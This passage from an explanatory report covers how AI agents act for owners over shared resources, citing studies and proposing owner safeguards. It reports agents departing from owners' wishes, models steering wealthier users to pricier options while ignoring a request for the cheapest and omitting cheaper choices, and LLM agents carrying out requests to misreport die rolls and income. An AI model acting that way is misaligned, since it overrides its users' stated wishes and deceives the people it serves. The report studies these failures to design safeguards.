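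Private disclosure avoids this. The coordinator could rerun a sample of past negotiations with a reference agent and tell only the owner the result, for example that the bike their agent sold for $38 would probably have fetched $65. The reruns take computing time, and the owner may not be able to afford a better agent anyway.

Guaranteed minimum shares protect an owner however weak its agent is, and they can also keep obedient agents from losing out to inflexible ones. Agents can partly enforce a minimum themselves by refusing low offers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Simulated people copy whoever earns more. AI agents that refuse low offers spread fairness much more effectively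 than AI agents that make generous ones. If proposers can offer either a half or a tenth, offering a half earns more once more than four in nine receivers refuse a tenth. But an owner whose agent refuses an offer loses the share it was offered, and an owner in urgent need can't hold out for a better one.

A minimum that the coordinator enforces doesn't require anyone to hold out, but it can leave capacity idle when an owner doesn't need its share. The minimum also has to cover the stock. In the game with a king, a rule that half the pool must stay untouched would sustain the pool, but if the other three took only $9 each from a full pool, the king could still take $33. Reserving $15 for each of the three would prevent this.

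Like karma credits, the guarantee must belong to each owner, not each account. If the coordinator divided the 12 machine hours equally among accounts and A registered four accounts while B and C registered one each, A would get eight hours and B and C would get two each.

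## When an agent's strategy departs from its owner's wishes

Even when an owner gets a fair share of a resource, their agent can use it in a way the owner would reject. Suppose the rules of a computing cluster let each agent use up to 14 units an hour. Four agents all use 10 units an hour throughout the working day, but most of their owners would have chosen a different strategy.

| Owner | What the owner would have chosen | Why the agent used 10 units | Departure |
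|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 units, because other people's work is more urgent | It gave no weight to other users | More selfish than its owner |
| 2 | 14 units, to meet a deadline | It left capacity for others without asking | More generous than its owner agreed to |
| 3 | Nothing until night, when the cluster is idle | It assumed the owner needed results the same day | Wrong guess about what the owner wants |
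| 4 | 10 units | It followed the owner's wish | None |

The four agents would submit the same code, behave the same way in a simulation and leave the same logs, so a coordinator that learns only their strategy can't tell which of them serve their owners well. Estimating an agent's goals from its choices doesn't solve this, because the owner might give other users more or less weight than the agent does. In the earlier single-round example, an agent that contributes must value each unit that others receive at more than a third of a unit for its owner. That is faithful to an owner who values it at 0.5, but too generous for one who values it at 0.2.

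The difference matters to the coordinator because owners who notice a departure may correct it. If the first three owners correct their agents' departures, the four agents' daytime use falls from 40 units an hour to 28. If only owner 2 does, it rises to 44.

A wrong guess about what its owner wants can also make an agent look selfish or generous. The first agent may have assumed that its owner didn't care about other users. The owner can check by telling the agent what they actually want. If the agent then cuts its use to 4 units, it was only missing information. If it keeps using 10, the cause is more likely to be its training or design, and further explanation may not help.

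Sometimes outside influence causes an agent to depart from its owner's wishes. In a shopping test in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase in all 60 trials when the shop was neutral, but in only 31 of 60 when the shop used eight ways of steering customers. Sponsored placement alone reduced the number to 38. A coordinator that lists a paid fast lane first could steer agents in the same way and then mistake their choices for their owners' wishes.

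### Guessing what an owner can afford

Agents with access to personal information may use it to guess how much their owners want to spend. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested this in 325,000 trials with 13 models. Each agent received a request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and a catalog of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs. In most conditions it could also read the user's profile or emails. The 32 invented users covered every combination of five traits with two levels each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. The researchers compared the average price of the options agents recommended to wealthy and poorer users.

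Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the difference for five of the models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
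| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | – |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | – |

The first two columns don't establish that the agents acted against their users. Wealthier people may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the agents' guess could be right. The last column is much stronger evidence, because these users had said what they wanted. Gemini's recommendations still averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, so it apparently followed its guess over the instruction. Opus had the largest gap on flights overall, but it came close to following the explicit instruction, so its problem seems to be mainly how it guesses when users don't state a preference. When agents recommended a more expensive flight to someone who had asked for the cheapest, they usually didn't mention the cheaper one.

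Hiding the user's financial details from the agent removed most of the gap, but hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. Agents that could read only the user's emails also inferred wealth from them. When agents had access to the whole inbox, the gap on flights was on average about a third of what it was when they had the profile.

The users in these trials each made only one request. They were also either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would among real owners. OpenAI says the version tested differs from its shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

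Agents can also misjudge what their owners care about by reacting too strongly to the information they see. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that ratings, prices and persuasive messages influenced agents' purchases far more than people's. Even the relatively modest effects on GPT-4o Mini were about 20 percentage points, more than four times the effects on people.

When agents share a resource, one agent's wrong guess about its owner's wishes can harm other owners too. In the earlier auction of two slots, A, B and C valued a slot at 10, 7 and 4. If C's agent inferred from its owner's wealth that a slot was worth 8, the agent would win a slot and pay 7. C would lose 3, B would go without, and the total value would fall from 17 to 14. The auction rewards an agent for reporting its beliefs honestly, so it can't correct a mistaken belief about the owner.

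### Why delegation led to cooperation in one experiment and cheating in another

Owners may also ask their agents for something different from what they would do themselves. In the collective-risk experiment described earlier, groups reached their target more often when agents played for their owners. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), the published version of that work, reports that only 4 of the 48 people who configured an agent made one that never contributed. In the condition with ready-made agents, most owners said they had wanted to maximize the group's chance of success, not their own gain.

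*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less honest when they delegated. Participants saw ten die rolls and received the reported number of cents for each. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls on their own or had a simple program do it.

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
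|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They gave the program a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have had a one-in-seven chance of choosing that setting, which is close to the 15% observed. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the scale alone doesn't explain the fall in honesty. The pattern was almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

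These experiments gave owners very different incentives. In the collective-risk game, an owner whose agent paid 2 units a round kept 20 of the original 40 if the group succeeded. An owner whose agent paid nothing kept all 40 if the others made up the difference, but only 4 on average if the group failed. In the die experiment, reporting a six every time raised the payment from 35 cents to 60, with no risk and no loss to other participants.

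The experiments also differed in how explicitly owners had to state what they wanted. In the collective-risk game, owners had to enter the exact amount their agent would pay in each situation. The dial let people ask for more profit without telling the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

A coordinator may therefore see both effects on the same resource. Owners who would lose if a lake collapsed have a reason to choose restrained agents. But when the same owners report how urgent their needs are, nobody can check what they say, so their situation is much more like the die experiment. A vague goal also makes it harder to tell when an agent has departed from its owner's wishes, because an owner who asked for maximum profit can later claim that the agent went further than intended.

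LLM agents followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. In the die experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The LLMs carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die experiment. These were older models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the owner's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most of the models.

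Owners with good intentions can also program agents that fail to carry them out. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the collective-risk game with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80, and groups that missed it had a 50% chance of losing what they had left. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups with programmed agents succeeded, compared with 37 of 44 groups of people playing for themselves. This undermines the finding of an earlier, smaller study that delegation helps groups succeed, although the lower risk and smaller groups may explain part of the difference between the studies.

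When each player could pay only 0, 2 or 4 a round, groups with agents contributed more on average than groups without them, so owners who delegated were not simply more selfish. But these groups' totals varied widely, and owners couldn't correct an agent during the game. After seeing the first result, owners could reprogram their agents for a second game, and their groups' average total fell from about 92 to 80, which was the target. A group whose total is likely to vary needs to aim higher than the target, because if totals are spread evenly around 80, half the groups still fail.

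### How people treat other people's agents

An agent's strategy can also change how others treat its owner. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five kinds of two-player game, and the rest judged whether decisions came from a person or an AI. In some conditions, players made one choice for when the other person decided and another for when ChatGPT decided on that person's behalf. A real person received the payoff in both cases.

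| Behavior toward the other player | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a game where cooperation is best if the other cooperates too | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Players who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as they did toward people. Owners delegated slightly more often when the other side wouldn't know (41% of cases, compared with 38%). Requiring agents to identify themselves could therefore reduce cooperation on a shared resource, and it would give owners a reason to hide their agents.

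ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is a good example of an overly generous agent. Each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the other player got 1. Because 49% of people cooperated with ChatGPT, its owner could expect about 3.0, while the other player got about 6.5. An agent that always defected would have earned its owner about 5.4.

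Players also withheld cooperation from an agent that would have cooperated every time, because they had no record of what it did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar misjudgement in groups of three people and three agents. In groups that missed their target, 12 of 15 people thought the people had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. Participants didn't learn the result of one game before playing the next, whereas people who deal with the same agent for months might come to trust it or learn to exploit it. The researchers also let some owners personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Personalization didn't restore cooperation, and participants doubted that seven answers could represent someone adequately.

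### Whether an agent should give way for the group

People disagree about what an agent owes its owner when the owner's interest conflicts with the group's. Hoshino and colleagues quote the economist Stephen Ross's 1973 definition, in which an agent acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" someone else. This definition leaves open whether an agent may give up something its owner would have kept.

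One answer is that the agent should pursue its owner's interest as fully as the rules allow, much as a lawyer does for a client. An owner who can't watch every decision needs to trust that the agent is acting for them. The agent also knows little about other users' needs, so it may make sacrifices for people who need the resource less. If B's agent in the two-slot auction reports a value of 3 instead of 7 to be considerate, C gets the slot and the total value falls from 17 to 14. If the rules produce a bad result, the coordinator can change them for everyone. An agent that quietly gives way leaves the faulty rules in place and its owner worse off.

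One reason for restraint is that rules are always incomplete. No rule stopped the assistant that booked a table at every restaurant in town, and no coordinator existed to write one. Restraint can also give others far more than the owner gives up, as in the four-agent common-pool game. An owner who didn't know which of the four agents would be theirs could expect 40 units if all four held back, but only about 29 if one used the resource heavily. Many owners would presumably agree to restraint on those terms, and if every agent is a full advocate, each owner may end up with 4 units.

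Each policy creates a problem of trust. Owners may abandon an agent that gives way once they see how much others gain as a result. In an additional study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, which earned them more. But in Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, owners whose groups had failed contributed more in the second game, although contributions within groups with agents were more unequal than in groups without them.

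An agent that never gives way may find that others refuse to cooperate with it. Whether this is enough to deter selfishness depends on how well others can tell agents apart. With the payoffs in Dvorak and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, let *p* be the share of others who cooperate with an agent known to cooperate, and *q* the share who cooperate with one known to defect. The cooperative agent earns 1 + 4*p* on average and the selfish one 3 + 5*q*, so cooperation pays only if

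*p* > 0.5 + 1.25*q*.

If nobody cooperates with known defectors, more than half of the others have to cooperate with known cooperators. If 20% still cooperate with defectors, the figure rises to 75%. The general distrust of AI found in the experiment affects cooperators and defectors alike, so it can't produce this difference in treatment, and an agent would need a record that others can check.

The strongest objection to unrequested restraint is that the owner hasn't agreed to accept the losses it causes. This objection is much weaker if the owner accepts a commitment in advance, since the agent can then keep it without being disloyal. Full advocacy is easier to defend where the coordinator has designed the rules for it, as in the auction, than where there are no rules or the harm falls on people who had no say in the rules.

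### Safeguards for owners

Owners should set limits as well as goals. Instead of "get my reports done quickly", an owner could specify that the reports are due at 6 a.m., that the agent may spend up to $5 on priority access, and that it must use no more than 4 units an hour when the cluster is above 90% of capacity. In the flight experiment, a numerical price cap brought the gap between wealthy and poorer users close to zero for most of the capable models. Part of this effect is mechanical, since a cap that excludes the most expensive three quarters of the catalog leaves less room for prices to differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed a gap, so ordinary software, not the model, should enforce important limits.

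The form that owners fill in should have them specify what the agent should do in particular cases, such as when the service slows down or when honest reporting would mean a longer wait. A dial from "considerate" to "maximum benefit" would repeat the weakness of the die experiment, because owners could ask for misconduct without naming it. Owners should also be able to handle some decisions themselves. In both experiments with written instructions, 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. People can't approve every request to an online service, but they could approve unusually large or expensive ones.

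Before deployment, the owner should see a summary of the strategy and its likely results in plain words. Even a rule that sounds sensible, such as "pay more when others pay less", can fail when every agent follows it, as it did in the earlier example with five identical agents. The summary could include how much the owner would receive in a normal week and in a crowded one, and how much others would lose because of the agent's use. It should also list the agent's assumptions, such as "I assumed you need this today", so that the owner can correct them.

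An owner who agrees to a group commitment needs to know the most they could lose, how long the commitment lasts and when the agent may stop. For example, an owner in the common-pool game could agree to hold back for 20 rounds as long as the other three agents do, which means giving up at most about 6 units compared with being the only heavy user. If the owner registers this agreement, the coordinator can compare the agent's strategy with it. The owner has to confirm the agreement through a channel the agent doesn't control, because otherwise an agent that has wrongly guessed what the owner wants will report that guess as the owner's wish.

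After deployment, an owner can check a sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose the owner reviews 50 past situations, without seeing how they turned out, and disagrees with the agent in 20. If the agent took too much in at least 15 of those 20, it probably has a consistent bias, because a split that uneven in either direction would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. If it took too much about as often as too little, it is more likely to be misjudging individual situations. A single wrong guess, such as overestimating the owner's wealth, can cause a consistent bias, so the owner should correct any such guess and test the agent again.

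Reviews and appeals depend on records of the agent's instructions and limits at the time, what it could see, and what it did. These records can contain private emails and business plans, so the owner or an independent reviewer should hold them, and the coordinator should see only what a dispute requires. If the agent exceeded a recorded limit, whoever supplied the agent should bear the cost. If it followed a vague instruction to maximize profit, the owner should bear the cost, because owners could otherwise benefit from an agent's misconduct and disown it afterward.

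An appeal can't restore fish that have already been caught or an appointment slot that has passed. The coordinator can give the people who lost out credits toward future access, and it can suspend an agent during an investigation. The suspended agent's owner should still have some way to use the resource without it, especially if the owner couldn't have seen the agent's mistake.
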